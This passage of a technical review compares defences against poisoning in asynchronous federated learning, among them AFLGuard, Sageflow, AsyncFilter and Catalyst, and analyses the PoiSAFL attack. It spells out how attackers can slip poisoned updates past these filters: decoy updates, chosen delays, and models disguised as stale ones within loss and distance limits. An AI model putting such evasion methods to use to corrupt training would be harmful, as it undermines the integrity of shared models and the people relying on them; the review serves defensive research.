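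C's late update of −10 also fails, because it is 9 away from a reference of −1. The server still sends C the current model, and C's next update, computed from that model, passes. C loses the work it did before the gap but suffers no lasting penalty. The same rule benefits free-riders, who get the model even when the server rejects their reports.

The theorem in *AFLGuard* holds for any number of attackers. At each step, the distance between the trained model and the best one shrinks by a factor of 1 − q, down to a remainder that is smaller when the trusted dataset is larger. The theorem assumes a strongly convex loss (a single valley with curved sides, which neural networks do not have), participants with the same kind of data, trusted data from the same source, and a reference that is never out of date. The distance shrinks only if q is positive, which the formula for q allows only when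 λ is below 1. This agrees with the picture of the circle, since with λ below 1 no accepted update points backwards and the number of attackers hardly matters. But the experiments used λ = 1.5 and λ = 1.8, so the theorem does not cover them.

### How well 100 trusted examples worked

Fang and colleagues gave the server 100 trusted examples for each dataset and made a fifth of the participants malicious. They tested label flipping, random noise, reversed gradients, a backdoor and an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the acceptance rule and designs updates to get past it. On the real datasets, half of the trusted examples came from a single class, to simulate a server whose data don't match the participants'. The figures are percentages of test examples the model got wrong.

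| Dataset | Plain training, no attack | Zeno++, no attack | Zeno++, adaptive attack | AFLGuard, no attack | AFLGuard, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 5 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 15 | 26 | 29 | 17 | 21 |
| Smartphone activity | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Tissue images | 21 | 31 | 64 | 22 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 26 | 41 | 82 | 26 | 36 |

Under the adaptive attack, BASGD's error was between 88 and 90 percent on all five datasets, and Kardam's was similar except on the smartphone activity data, where it was 52 percent. AFLGuard's error on the digits also stayed close to that of unattacked training when 45 percent of participants were malicious. The success rate of backdoor attacks against AFLGuard never exceeded 4 percent in these tests. The server's 100 digits were not enough to train an accurate model without the participants, since training on them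 alone gave an error of 21 percent.

Updates up to 50 versions old barely changed AFLGuard's error on the digits. This is limited evidence for participants like C, because 50 versions are only a fortieth of that training run and Fang and colleagues measured only the finished model. That model might have turned out just as well if the server had rejected every late update.

They then varied the mismatch. The next table gives the error under the adaptive attack, with AFLGuard's figure first and Zeno++'s second.

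| Dataset | Trusted data matched | Half from one class | 80 percent from one class | All from one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6 / 7 | 7 / 10 | 10 / 88 | 12 / 90 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 19 / 26 | 21 / 29 | 22 / 72 | 25 / 90 |
| Smartphone activity | 5 / 7 | 5 / 8 | 9 / 14 | 54 / 55 |
| Tissue images | 29 / 44 | 33 / 64 | 51 / 77 | 62 / 88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 / 77 | 36 / 82 | 36 / 90 | 39 / 90 |

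If the server computes its reference from images of only one class, the reference points in a poor direction. Many honest updates then make a wide angle with it, and Zeno++ rejects them. AFLGuard probably rejects fewer of them because its large λ gives it a wide acceptance circle, though the same λ also lets an attacker take half a step backwards.

Choosing λ takes data as well. In the attack tests on the digits, λ = 0.5 gave a large error because the server rejected so many honest updates, and λ = 5 let reversed gradients through. Fang and colleagues found good values with another 200 examples, drawn evenly from the participants' own training data. An operator whose only clean data don't match the participants' data would have to choose λ without such examples.

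### Sageflow: groups, entropy and loss

Park, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Sageflow*, use trusted data to test whole models instead of gradients, and they test them in batches. Their system is semi-asynchronous. At fixed intervals the server combines whatever models have arrived, and a model that misses one deadline counts at a later one. At each deadline the server does the following:

1. It groups the models by the version from which their senders started, so that every model in a group is equally late.
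2. It runs each model on the trusted dataset and discards those whose predictions are too uncertain.
3. It averages the rest of each group, giving a model less weight the more errors it makes on the trusted dataset.
4. It averages the groups. A group's weight is proportional to its amount of data, divided by (1 + rounds late)^a.
5. It mixes the result with the old model.

In the second step, the server measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p runs over the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. With ten classes, a model that gives each class 10 percent has an entropy of 2.3, the maximum. A model that gives 90 percent to one class and spreads the rest evenly has an entropy of about 0.5. In most of the attack tests, the server discarded models whose average entropy was above 1.

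This filter suits an attack that Park and colleagues use, in which the malicious participant multiplies its model by −0.1, making it predict almost at random. Early in training, loss (the penalty for wrong predictions that training tries to reduce) does not distinguish this model from honest ones, because honest participants who hold only two of the ten classes also do badly on the other eight. But the honest models are confident about the classes they were trained on, which keeps their entropy low.

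A model trained on false labels is just as confident as an honest one, so it passes the entropy filter. But its loss is high, and the third step weights each model in proportion to its amount of training data divided by loss^δ. Suppose four honest models each have a loss of 0.5, a poisoned one has a loss of 10, and all five participants hold the same amount of data. With δ = 1, the poisoned model gets about 1 percent of the weight.

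The weights within a group always add up to 1, so a model that is alone in its group gets the group's whole weight, however high its loss. An attacker can therefore escape the third step by delaying a model trained on false labels until no other model shares its group. Only the discount for lateness then limits the harm.

Sageflow is fairly generous to C. If C returns eight rounds late, its model forms a group of one. Provided it passes the entropy filter, the model keeps a third of its normal weight with a = 0.5, or a twenty-seventh with a = 1.5, the two values the paper tests. A strict entropy threshold would hurt honest participants whatever their connection. At a threshold of 0.3, the server discarded so many honest models that training went badly.

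The tests used 100 participants, and the server held 2 percent of the training images. Models arrived up to two rounds late. In the backdoor tests, each participant held a random, uneven mix of classes, and a tenth of the participants in each round were malicious. In the other tests, each participant held images from only two classes, a severe case of non-IID data, and a fifth of the participants in each round were malicious. The CIFAR-10 results below include the geometric median, a robust average defined as the point with the smallest total distance to all the models.

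| Method | Accuracy, models multiplied by −0.1 | Accuracy, false labels | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sageflow | 63.8 | 64.9 | 5.6 |
| Sageflow's checks, one model at a time | 53.0 | 51.3 | 91.3 |
| Geometric median within equally late groups | 10.0 | 64.2 | 90.8 |
| Geometric median, waiting for everyone | 17.2 | 58.5 | 81.7 |
| Zeno+, the costlier prototype of Zeno++ | 9.2 | 10.0 | did not train |

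In the second row, the server used the same trusted data and the same two checks in both cases. It stopped the backdoor when it judged models in groups, but failed almost completely when it judged each one on arrival. Weighting by loss requires other models for comparison. At least with these checks, trusted data therefore do not fully replace the batch of models that is missing in asynchronous training.

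Sageflow has other limits. It merely slowed backdoor attacks in which the attackers did not enlarge their models, and label flipping succeeded once half the participants were malicious. Sageflow still did best when Park and colleagues tested delays of up to eight rounds, but they drew each delay at random, so no participant was always late. Unlike Fang and colleagues, they did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence, and neither group tested poisoned models disguised as late ones.

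Sageflow's convergence theorem guarantees less protection than it appears to. For strongly convex losses, Park and colleagues bound the final error by a sum that includes one term for late models and another for malicious ones. The malicious term is the weighted extra loss of the malicious models that get past the filter, and the theorem does not guarantee that it is small. The argument that it will be small relies on poisoned models having a much higher loss than honest models in the same group.

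### The dispute over trusted datasets

Critics object that the server should not have such data, since federated learning is meant for participants who keep their data private. Cox and colleagues call a dataset on the server a strong assumption and a privacy problem. *Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) says it is difficult to obtain in large distributed systems. *FL-OA* (2026) adds that a trusted dataset usually differs from participants' data, which moves the reference away from honest updates and makes malicious ones harder to find. The paper notes that this mismatch remains in an earlier scheme where an outside auditor holds the data.

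Defenders answer that a small or imperfect sample may be enough, and that many operators can get one. Fang and colleagues suggest that Google could collect typing data for its Gboard keyboard from its own employees. Park and colleagues point to anonymous medical data that are already public. Xie and colleagues propose buying a dataset from a trusted third party, or asking a few trusted participants to upload data with noise added to protect privacy. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) uses the server's data for training as well as filtering. It builds on an earlier method for cases where the server has little data, which may not resemble the participants' data.

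The experiments suggest that the server needs only a small dataset. AFLGuard needed 100 examples to filter updates. Sageflow worked on Fashion-MNIST with 1 percent of the training data, about 600 images, though it weakened at 0.03 percent, about 18. In a chest X-ray test with ten participants, one of them malicious, Sageflow needed only 15 images on the server, five for each diagnosis, and was the only method to withstand both false labels and poisoned models. That test was small, measuring accuracy on 66 images, but it resembles a real use in which clinics hold two dozen X-rays each and a central hospital has a few public ones.

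The evidence on mismatch is much less reassuring. AFLGuard did worst on smartphone activity and tissue images. The smartphone data are the only set in its tests divided by real user, with each person's phone as one participant, and the tissue images are the only medical set. Tests on the digits and CIFAR-10, where mismatch did little harm, may therefore overstate how well the method works. Both papers also created mismatch by drawing the server's data from the same collection as the participants' data, with too many examples of some classes. Neither tested differences in the examples themselves, such as images from a different hospital's scanner or text from employees who type differently from the public.

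None of the three papers tested the privacy of its proposal. The researchers took most of their trusted data from the data meant for participants. To vary the amount of trusted data, Park and colleagues had each participant send the server a share of its own. Xie and colleagues suggested adding noise but did not try it. All three methods require the server to see every update separately, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation, as Park and colleagues acknowledge for Sageflow. An operator that can lawfully collect a few hundred representative examples has good reason to use them. For a group of hospitals that cannot share any patient records, public data from elsewhere might work, but these experiments give little basis for relying on it.

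Even a well-matched sample of 100 examples will contain few or none from a rare group. If C is the only participant with recordings of a rare dialect, the reference reflects everyone else's speech, and the server may reject C's updates because they contain information the model lacks. This loss would barely change the average test error. Xie and colleagues report how many honest gradients their server rejected overall, but none of the three papers reports whose updates were rejected.

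## Comparing updates that are equally late: AsyncFilter and Catalyst

A server without trusted data can still judge a late update fairly by comparing it only with equally late ones. AsyncFilter and Catalyst, both from 2024, work this way. AsyncFilter builds on Kang and Li's finding that updates cluster by staleness. A poisoned update should therefore lie further from the centre of its cluster than an honest one, however late either is.

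### AsyncFilter step by step

AsyncFilter runs on a semi-asynchronous server and filters each batch of updates before the server combines them.

1. The server sorts the updates into groups by staleness.
2. It keeps a running estimate of the typical update in each group. In round t, each new update shifts the estimate: new estimate = t/(t+1) × old estimate + 1/(t+1) × update.
3. It gives each update a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The score is the update's distance from its own group's estimate, divided by the square root of the sum of its squared distances from all the groups' estimates.
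4. It splits the scores into three clusters with k-means, an algorithm that puts each value in the cluster whose mean is nearest. It discards the updates in the highest-scoring cluster and accepts those in the lowest. Updates in the middle cluster may contribute "at a later stage".

The middle cluster is meant for honest participants with unusual data. Some weak attackers also fall into it, but Kang and Li found that a few of these do little harm, whereas excluding honest participants noticeably lowers accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, three clusters gave better accuracy than two under all four attacks they tried.

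In the one-parameter model used earlier, the parameter is 9 in version 8. Six updates arrive, four computed from version 8 and two from version 0. The estimates for these two groups are −1 and −10, respectively.

| Update | Staleness | Distance from own group's estimate | Distance from the other estimate | Score | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: −1.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 8.9 | 0.01 | lowest |
| B: −0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 0.01 | lowest |
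| Clinic with unusual data: −2 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0.12 | middle |
| Attacker: +50 | 0 | 51 | 60 | 0.65 | highest |
| C: −10 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 0.00 | lowest |
| Another late participant: −9.8 | 8 | 0.2 | 8.8 | 0.02 | lowest |

The server discards the +50. C's −10, which the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all treated like an attack, now gets the lowest score in the batch. AsyncFilter only decides which updates to include, so the server then weights C's update by its usual rule for late updates. With the default settings in Kang and Li's tests, the server rejects any update that is 20 or more versions old, so if C is away that long, it loses the work it did before the gap.

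### Who gets removed

AsyncFilter always discards the highest-scoring cluster, even when nobody is attacking. The server kept the clinic's update only because the attacker's +50 scored higher. If the +50 were an honest −1, the clinic's 0.12 would be the highest score in the batch. The clinic's update would then form the top cluster by itself, and the server would discard it.

*FLDetector* (2022) describes a detector for synchronous training that avoids this mistake. It predicts each participant's next update from earlier ones and scores how far the actual update is from the prediction. Unlike AsyncFilter, it checks whether the scores form more than one cluster before removing anyone, using a statistical test called the Gap statistic.

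A fixed number of clusters also lets attackers use decoys. If a second attacker sends +5 alongside the +50, the +5 scores 0.37 and is the only update in the middle cluster. The server discards the +50, which acts as the decoy, and lets the +5 through.

Attackers may also outnumber honest participants at a staleness level that few of them occupy. The default settings allow 20 levels for a batch of 40 updates, and most participants are fast, so the higher levels will often hold at most two updates. Suppose two attackers delay their updates until they are as late as C's, and each sends +50. If no one else reports at that level and the group's estimate is the average of the three updates, the estimate is +30. The attackers then each score 0.37 and C scores 0.98, so the server discards C's update and keeps theirs.

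How serious this is depends on a detail that Kang and Li leave unclear. Their formula groups updates by staleness, but they describe the running estimate as pooling updates that started from the same version of the model, including those that arrived on time in earlier rounds. Under the second reading, the server would compare C's update with an estimate built from many punctual updates, and two late ones could not shift it far. The tests do not settle the question, because Kang and Li chose the attackers at random and did not let them pick their delays.

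Kang and Li also prove that attackers who reverse their true updates have a higher expected score than honest participants. The proof assumes that no honest gradient differs from the average gradient by more than A times the average's length. If gradients contain no random noise, A can be at most about 1.4. This limit is hard to meet late in training, when the average gradient shrinks but participants' data still differ. The clinic in the earlier example, whose own data put the best value at 14 instead of 10, exceeds the limit once the parameter passes about 7.2.

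Kang and Li say that AsyncFilter can work alongside "secure aggregation techniques", but ordinary secure aggregation would hide the individual updates that the server has to score.

### Gains and losses in the tests

Kang and Li tested AsyncFilter with 100 participants, 20 of them malicious. The server combined updates whenever 40 had arrived, and each participant's images came mostly from a few classes. The table gives final accuracy in percent, first for undefended FedBuff and then for AsyncFilter.

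| Dataset | Gradient deviation | LIE | Min-Max | Min-Sum | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 86.6 / 93.0 | 96.9 / 95.6 | 89.0 / 93.9 | 97.4 / 97.3 | 97.0 / 97.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 72.2 / 79.1 | 86.2 / 83.1 | 77.4 / 81.0 | 65.9 / 86.1 | 86.5 / 85.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.3 / 76.2 | 52.0 / 60.2 | 84.7 / 83.8 | 85.2 / 85.6 | 83.9 / 84.8 |
| CINIC-10 | 10.0 / 49.2 | 26.3 / 53.2 | 17.3 / 56.8 | 51.3 / 52.3 | 56.0 / 53.4 |

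AsyncFilter helped in 12 of the 16 attack tests, and it helped most where the damage was worst. On CINIC-10, gradient deviation reduced FedBuff to random guessing, and AsyncFilter recovered most of the loss. Small differences in the table mean little, since AsyncFilter did better on CINIC-10 under Min-Max than with no attack. It is therefore hard to tell from the last column how much accuracy AsyncFilter loses by always removing a cluster. In that column, it gains a little on two datasets and loses 1.2 and 2.6 points on the other two.

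AsyncFilter probably does perform worse than FedBuff under LIE on Fashion-MNIST, because the gap recurred. It scored 3.1 points lower in the main test, 3.0 points lower when Kang and Li made the data more uneven, and 2.2 points lower when they doubled the number of attackers. The two tied only in a test with a few very fast devices and many slow ones. LIE keeps its updates close to the average, so the top cluster probably contained honest participants with unusual data instead of attackers.

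Kang and Li argue that an attacker has a negligible effect on the model if it stays closer to the average than such honest participants do. Their CIFAR-10 results contradict this. LIE cut FedBuff's accuracy from 83.9 to 52.0 percent, and AsyncFilter raised it only to 60.2 percent.

With 40 attackers, AsyncFilter reached only 38.1 percent accuracy on CINIC-10 and 31.3 percent on Fashion-MNIST under the gradient deviation attack, though FedBuff reached just 10 percent on both. Under the Min-Sum attack on CINIC-10, AsyncFilter's accuracy was 46.9 percent, lower than the 51.7 percent reached with no defence. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under attack also fell as Kang and Li raised the staleness limit from 5 versions to 20, which allowed later updates.

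The only other defence in these tests was FLDetector, which ignores staleness. With 20 attackers, AsyncFilter beat FLDetector or matched it to within 0.1 percentage points on all four datasets. FLDetector lowered accuracy in every test on the digits, and under LIE on CINIC-10 it left the model at 10.3 percent, compared with 26.3 for FedBuff. It beat AsyncFilter in a few of the harder tests, for example under gradient deviation on CINIC-10 with more uneven data (46.3 percent against 41.0).

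Plato, the open-source framework that Kang and Li used, has a documentation page, *Poisoning Detection*, with configuration files for rerunning several of the experiments. For one CINIC-10 test, the page lists a more uneven data split than their paper does, so anyone repeating that test should check the setting.

The choice of baselines reflects a mistake about earlier work. Kang and Li write that only two studies, AFLGuard and Zeno++, had dealt with attacks on asynchronous training, and they present AsyncFilter as the first defence for a server that holds no data. Kardam (2018) and BASGD (2021) had already defended such servers, and Sageflow (2021) was another earlier defence, though it uses server data. Gao and colleagues list all five as asynchronous defences. Because Kang and Li left them out, their tests cannot show whether AsyncFilter works better than any of them.

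### From FLAME to Catalyst

Cox and colleagues' Catalyst groups updates explicitly by the model version they started from. It takes its filter from FLAME, a defence against backdoors in synchronous training.

In *FLAME*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) criticised defences that split updates into two clusters and always discard the smaller one. If there is no attack, such a defence discards honest updates. If the number of clusters is fixed, an attacker can plant at least that many different backdoors at once, and one of them will then likely share a cluster with honest updates. AsyncFilter, published three years later, has versions of both problems.

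FLAME works on a full batch of n models:

1. The server measures the angle between every pair of models. Enlarging an update's effect on the model's length does not help an attacker here, because only direction counts.
2. It runs HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points and decides for itself how many there are. FLAME requires a cluster to contain more than half of the models, so there can be only one. Everything outside it is an outlier, and the server discards it.
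3. It shortens any remaining update that is longer than the median length of all n updates.
4. It averages the results and adds a little random noise, to wash out backdoors too subtle for the earlier steps.

When all participants are honest and their models are similar, the cluster contains every model, so none is discarded. The method assumes that attackers are a minority in the batch.

FLAME alone is poorly suited to asynchronous training because the server must either wait for all participants or ignore late ones. Catalyst waits only for 2f + 1 updates trained on the newest version, where f is the number of attackers it must tolerate. It then filters them as FLAME does and produces the next version. Fast participants stay idle until then. Cox and colleagues call the method asynchronous, while Gao and colleagues class it as semi-asynchronous because the server waits for a batch. If there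 are exactly 2f + 1 participants, the server waits for all of them, so training is synchronous.

### One late update in Catalyst

Suppose there are 40 participants and f is 10, as in most of the tests, so each new version needs 21 fresh updates. C receives version 6 and loses its connection. By the time it reconnects and delivers its update, the model has reached version 9.

1. The server checks that C has not already reported on version 6, since it accepts only one update per participant and version. It also checks that version 6 is among the latest five.
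2. It stores the update and sends C version 9 straight away, so that C can start training on the current model.
3. Once 21 updates trained on version 9 have arrived, the server puts C's old update together with the other updates on version 6 and clusters them all again.
4. If C's update falls in the largest cluster, the server accepts it and clips it to the length limit it used for the first 21 updates on version 6. A new limit could give late updates too much influence.
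5. It adds C's change to the new model with a weight of 1/(9 − 6) × 1/40 × η. The first factor is the discount for staleness, the second is C's share of the participants, and η is the learning rate.

The second clustering can also clear an honest participant whom the server wrongly rejected the first time. This is most likely early in training.

C's update is kept but has little influence. With the learning rate of 0.25 that Cox and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, its weight is 1/480. If all 21 fresh updates pass, each has a weight of 1/21, so C's late update has about 4 percent of the influence of a fresh one. At the rate of 0.05 they used for the digits, it has less than 1 percent. The paper's formula has a minus sign where it needs a plus. This is presumably a misprint, because the formula as printed would move the model away from what C had learned.

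Version 9 is the more valuable thing C gets, because its next update can be one of the 21 that count in full. C gets the newest version even if its old update comes too late to use. The server stops accepting updates on version 6 only after the others have delivered 105 fresh ones, 21 for each of five versions.

Attackers who report late gain less under Catalyst than under AsyncFilter. Catalyst does not move the model to a new version until 21 different participants have sent updates for the current one, and it counts each participant only once. Ten attackers can therefore never supply most of the updates for any version, whenever they send them. This holds only if participants cannot sign up under several names.

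The waiting that provides this protection can also stop the training. If the ten attackers send nothing, the server needs fresh updates from 21 of the 30 honest participants. When more than nine of those participants are offline, the server cannot produce a new version of the model until enough of them return.

Comparing equally late updates does not help a participant whose data are unusual. If a clinic's updates point in a different direction from the majority's, they fall outside the cluster whether they arrive on time or late.

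### How Catalyst performed

Cox and colleagues tested Catalyst on the digits and CIFAR-10 in the same way as Kardam and BASGD, and compared all the methods on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. The image results are again the percentage of images classified correctly. The text results are perplexities, which measure how uncertain the model is about what comes next, so lower is better. A perplexity of 1,000 is like guessing among 1,000 equally likely options. A star again marks runs that broke down early.

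| | No attack | Random noise | Reversed and multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST): Catalyst | 89.4 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| CIFAR-10: Catalyst | 64.6 | 62.2 | 68.7 |
| WikiText-2: FedAsync | 1,507 | 18,335* | no result |
| WikiText-2: Kardam | 1,341 | 18,508* | no result |
| WikiText-2: BASGD | 1,062 | 1,854 | 1,878 |
| WikiText-2: Catalyst | 1,060 | 1,203 | 1,509 |

Catalyst did best in every column with an attack. Against reversed gradients on CIFAR-10, it was 29 percentage points ahead of BASGD, the only other method that worked. Its lead under the same attack on text is uncertain because the result varied by several hundred points over three runs. A backdoor attack on the digit data succeeded only 0.5 percent of the time against Catalyst, far less often than against Kardam or BASGD. Catalyst also held up when nearly 45 percent of clients were attackers, the share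 at which BASGD began to weaken.

Two choices in the experimental set-up favour Catalyst or leave its drawbacks untested. Cox and colleagues gave all methods the same learning rate on each dataset, and they attribute Kardam's good results when there is no attack to its insensitivity to that rate, so the other baselines might have done better with their own settings. They also matched f to the actual number of attackers, so Catalyst needed two updates per version with no attack and 21 with ten attackers. A real operator has to choose f without knowing who is malicious, and the experiments did not include a server that waits for 21 updates when every client is honest.

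The attacks on Catalyst were also fairly conspicuous. Cox and colleagues did not try LIE, Min-Max or Min-Sum, which Kang and Li used against AsyncFilter, so the two defences cannot be ranked. An update that stays close to the honest direction would pass Catalyst's clustering, leaving only clipping and noise to limit it.

Cox and colleagues adapted FLAME to proceed after 2f + 1 updates and compared it with Catalyst. FLAME did worse when f was small relative to the number of participants, which is when it ignores the most latecomers. This supports using latecomers' updates, but it is unclear how much of Catalyst's advantage came from them, since they carry little weight. The main tests also included no long delays. The standard deviation of training times was only a fifth of the mean, so the slowest of 40 participants would typically take less than one and a half times as long as the average.

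Both defences compare the numbers inside updates or models. In *Byzantine-Robust Asynchronous Federated Learning via Feature Fingerprinting*, Shen, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons become unreliable when participants differ in data and devices. Their method, Belisa, instead compares how models internally represent the same inputs. The server measures how far each participant's representations differ from those of a reference model trained on public data, and clusters these differences to find malicious models. Across six datasets and five attacks, Belisa's average error was 0.42 times that of the methods they compared it with. Shen and colleagues call Belisa the first Byzantine-robust framework for asynchronous federated learning, overlooking even more earlier work than Kang and Li did. Belisa also makes the server depend on outside data again, and a clinic whose patient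 data is very different from the public data may produce representations as unusual as its updates.

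## Poisoned models that pass for late ones: the PoiSAFL attack

The tests of these defences did not include an attacker who passed off a harmful model as a late one. *PoiSAFL* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents such an attack on semi-asynchronous training and tests it against eight defences, including AFLGuard and Sageflow. On three image datasets, the attack lowered accuracy by at least 8 percentage points under every defence.

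### How tolerance gives cover

In semi-asynchronous federated learning, the models in a batch normally differ because participants trained them from different versions of the global model. Pang and colleagues plotted the updates from a single round without an attack and found them far more scattered than in synchronous training, even though all participants had the same kind of data.

A server that wants to use late work has to accept models that are less accurate than the current one and some distance away from it. The most outdated honest model marks how far this tolerance must stretch, and PoiSAFL keeps its harmful models within limits based on that model:

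- **Loss:** at most β times the loss of the most outdated honest model, with β = 2.5 in the tests.
- **Distance from the current model:** at most γ times the distance of the most outdated honest model, with γ = 0.8.

The attacker cannot see honest participants' models, so it estimates both limits from an old model of its own. The loss limit is loose because an honest model may do badly for reasons other than lateness. The distance limit is tight because a batch may contain no model of the maximum age, and because a defence might discard the most distant fifth of the models. The harmful models also have to make confident predictions, since Sageflow discards models whose predictions are uncertain.

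In the one-parameter example, the best value is 10, and the model has reached 9 in version 8. A participant who trains from version 8 sends back 9.25. The table shows how far the attacker can pull in the opposite direction, depending on the oldest work the server accepts.

| Oldest work accepted | Honest model trained from it | Distance from 9 | Lowest value the attacker can send |
|---|---|---|---|
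| 2 versions old | 8.67 | 0.33 | 8.73 |
| 4 versions old | 7.63 | 1.37 | 7.90 |
| 8 versions old | 2.5 | 6.5 | 3.8 |

The last row shows participant C, which trained from version 0 and then lost its connection. If the server accepts C's 2.5, it cannot reject the attacker's 3.8 as too far away or too inaccurate, since 3.8 is both closer and more accurate. A real model has very many parameters, so the attacker can also choose among many directions at the same distance. The loss limit then matters more, because a short step in a bad direction can ruin a model's predictions.

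Pang and colleagues also argue that semi-asynchronous training can be riskier than fully asynchronous training, because batches give slow participants more influence. They made the slowest fifth of 60 participants malicious and found that label flipping and sign flipping did more harm in the semi-asynchronous system. But they compared the two systems over the same number of rounds, and an asynchronous round contains only one update. At the training times used in their main tests, the slow attackers would send about 100 updates in 50 semi-asynchronous rounds and about four in 50 asynchronous ones. The result is therefore weak evidence about which system is safer for the same amount of training. It also doesn't apply to PoiSAFL, whose attackers are never slow.

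### Attackers that always report on time

PoiSAFL's models are as inaccurate and as distant as late ones, but they arrive on time. Pang and colleagues assume that the attacker has enough computing power to produce a harmful model faster than the fastest honest participant can train, so all the participants it controls report in every round, using the newest version. Their staleness is always 1, the lowest possible value in this system, and a staleness discount therefore never reduces the weight of their models. In the example, the usual discount would cut the weight of C's 2.5 to a third, while the attacker's 3.8 would count in full.

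Reporting quickly also increases the attackers' share of the models the server combines. In the main tests, 12 of the 60 participants were malicious, and honest participants took between one and six time units to train. After each time unit, the server combined the models that had arrived. On average, about 19 honest models and 12 malicious ones would arrive per unit, so 20 percent of the participants supplied nearly 40 percent of each batch. If the attackers had reported at their devices' natural speeds, they would have supplied about 22 percent.

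This matters even for a defence as simple as the median. If all the attackers push a parameter in the same direction, they move the median to about the 36th percentile of the honest values when they make up 22 percent of the batch, and to about the 19th when they make up 39 percent. For normally distributed values, the second shift is about two and a half times as large as the first.

PoiSAFL's attackers also push in much the same direction round after round. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) had found that malicious participants in earlier attacks coordinate within a round but not between rounds, so their effects partly cancel out.

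### Results under eight defences

Pang and colleagues tested the attack on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, which contains images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The attack began after 100 of 150 rounds on Fashion-MNIST and after 200 of 250 on the other two, so it had 50 rounds to damage an already well-trained model. Each batch moved the model only a fifth of the way towards the combined result.

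Four of the defences compare the participants' models with each other or limit their size:

- the median;
- the trimmed mean;
- norm clipping, which shortens long updates before averaging;
- FLARE, which compares the models' internal representations just before the final prediction and gives outliers less weight.

The other four use trusted data:

- AFLGuard;
- Sageflow;
- Efilter, which is Sageflow's entropy filter on its own;
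- LFR, which removes models that would raise the loss on the server's data.

On Fashion-MNIST, these servers held nearly 1,000 images that matched the participants' data, ten times as many examples as AFLGuard had in its own tests.

For comparison, Pang and colleagues ran six older attacks: label flipping, sign flipping, LIE, Min-Sum, and two called LA and Grad that optimise malicious updates against robust aggregation. The table shows the results on Fashion-MNIST with evenly spread data. The last three columns give the drop in accuracy in percentage points. In the final column, the attacker knew the type of defence it faced.

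| Defence | Accuracy without attack (%) | Worst older attack | PoiSAFL | PoiSAFL, defence type known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 89.1 | 7.1 | 58.8 | 79.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 89.9 | 11.8 | 36.2 | 79.5 |
| Norm clipping | 89.8 | 2.3 | 12.7 | 69.3 |
| FLARE | 89.2 | 21.8 | 22.9 | 50.3 |
| AFLGuard | 89.9 | 0.2 | 17.6 | 38.4 |
| LFR | 89.5 | 0.6 | 47.8 | 79.5 |
| Efilter | 89.3 | 4.9 | 48.4 | 79.6 |
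| Sageflow | 89.4 | 0.9 | 28.2 | 79.4 |

AFLGuard and Sageflow almost completely stopped the older attacks but not PoiSAFL. The median did worst against PoiSAFL, leaving the model only about 30 percent accurate. On CIFAR-10, where accuracy without an attack was 77 to 78 percent, PoiSAFL lowered accuracy by 56.7 percentage points under the median, 17.2 under Sageflow and 14.1 under AFLGuard. It did less harm to accuracy on the traffic signs, reducing it by between 11 and 24 points when the data were evenly spread.

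The comparison with older attacks is less fair than it looks, because Pang and colleagues gave every attack the same knowledge but not the same speed. The older attacks ran on randomly chosen participants that reported at their natural pace, which Pang and colleagues cite as a reason those attacks were weak. No test gave the older attacks PoiSAFL's speed or slowed PoiSAFL's attackers to a normal pace. The tests therefore don't show how much disguise, speed and consistency each contributed to the gap between 0.2 and 17.6 points under AFLGuard. The older attacks also date from 2019 to 2021. PoisonedFL, which Xie, Fang and Gong built to keep its direction across rounds, would have been a closer comparison.

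FLARE was the exception, as some older attacks did more damage than PoiSAFL against it. On CIFAR-10, five of the six older attacks caused drops of between 37 and 46 points, while PoiSAFL caused a drop of 21.6. On the traffic signs, Grad caused drops of 22.8 points with evenly spread data and 26.1 with uneven data, compared with 16.3 and 15.4 for PoiSAFL. Pang and colleagues explain that PoiSAFL keeps the model as a whole close to the honest ones, but leaves the similarity of their representations, which FLARE inspects, partly to chance.

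FLARE is still not a good defence. Plain label flipping lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 44.6 points under FLARE, but by no more than 9 under any of the other seven defences. PoiSAFL also did far more damage once the attacker knew about FLARE, lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 65.3 points. The exception suggests at most that internal representations contain clues that a comparison of whole models misses. The later defence Belisa also relies on such representations.

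### What makes the attack stronger

Pang and colleagues say that the attack generally does more harm when participants' data differ more, because honest models then also differ more. On Fashion-MNIST, uneven data increased the damage under seven of the eight defences. The accuracy loss rose from 28.2 to 60.9 points under Sageflow, and from 12.7 to 78.5 under norm clipping, which left the model no more accurate than random guessing. Under the trimmed mean, however, the loss fell from 36.2 to 22.3 points, almost exactly what the best older attack caused.

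Contrary to the general claim, uneven data reduced the damage on the traffic signs under four of the eight defences. Under AFLGuard, the damage fell from 15.7 to 8.2 points, about the same as LIE's 8.1. All these figures are averages of three runs, and Pang and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied, so small differences may be due to chance.

Pang and colleagues also tested maximum staleness limits of three and nine, in addition to six. The attack did more harm at higher limits under all five defences they tried. They attribute this to the greater variety among honest models, which gives the attacker more room. But a higher limit in this set-up probably also increased the attackers' share of each batch. If honest training times were always spread evenly up to the limit, 12 attackers reporting every round would supply about 29 percent of each batch at a limit of three, 38 percent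 at six and 44 percent at nine. Separating the two effects would require keeping the attackers' share constant as the limit changed.

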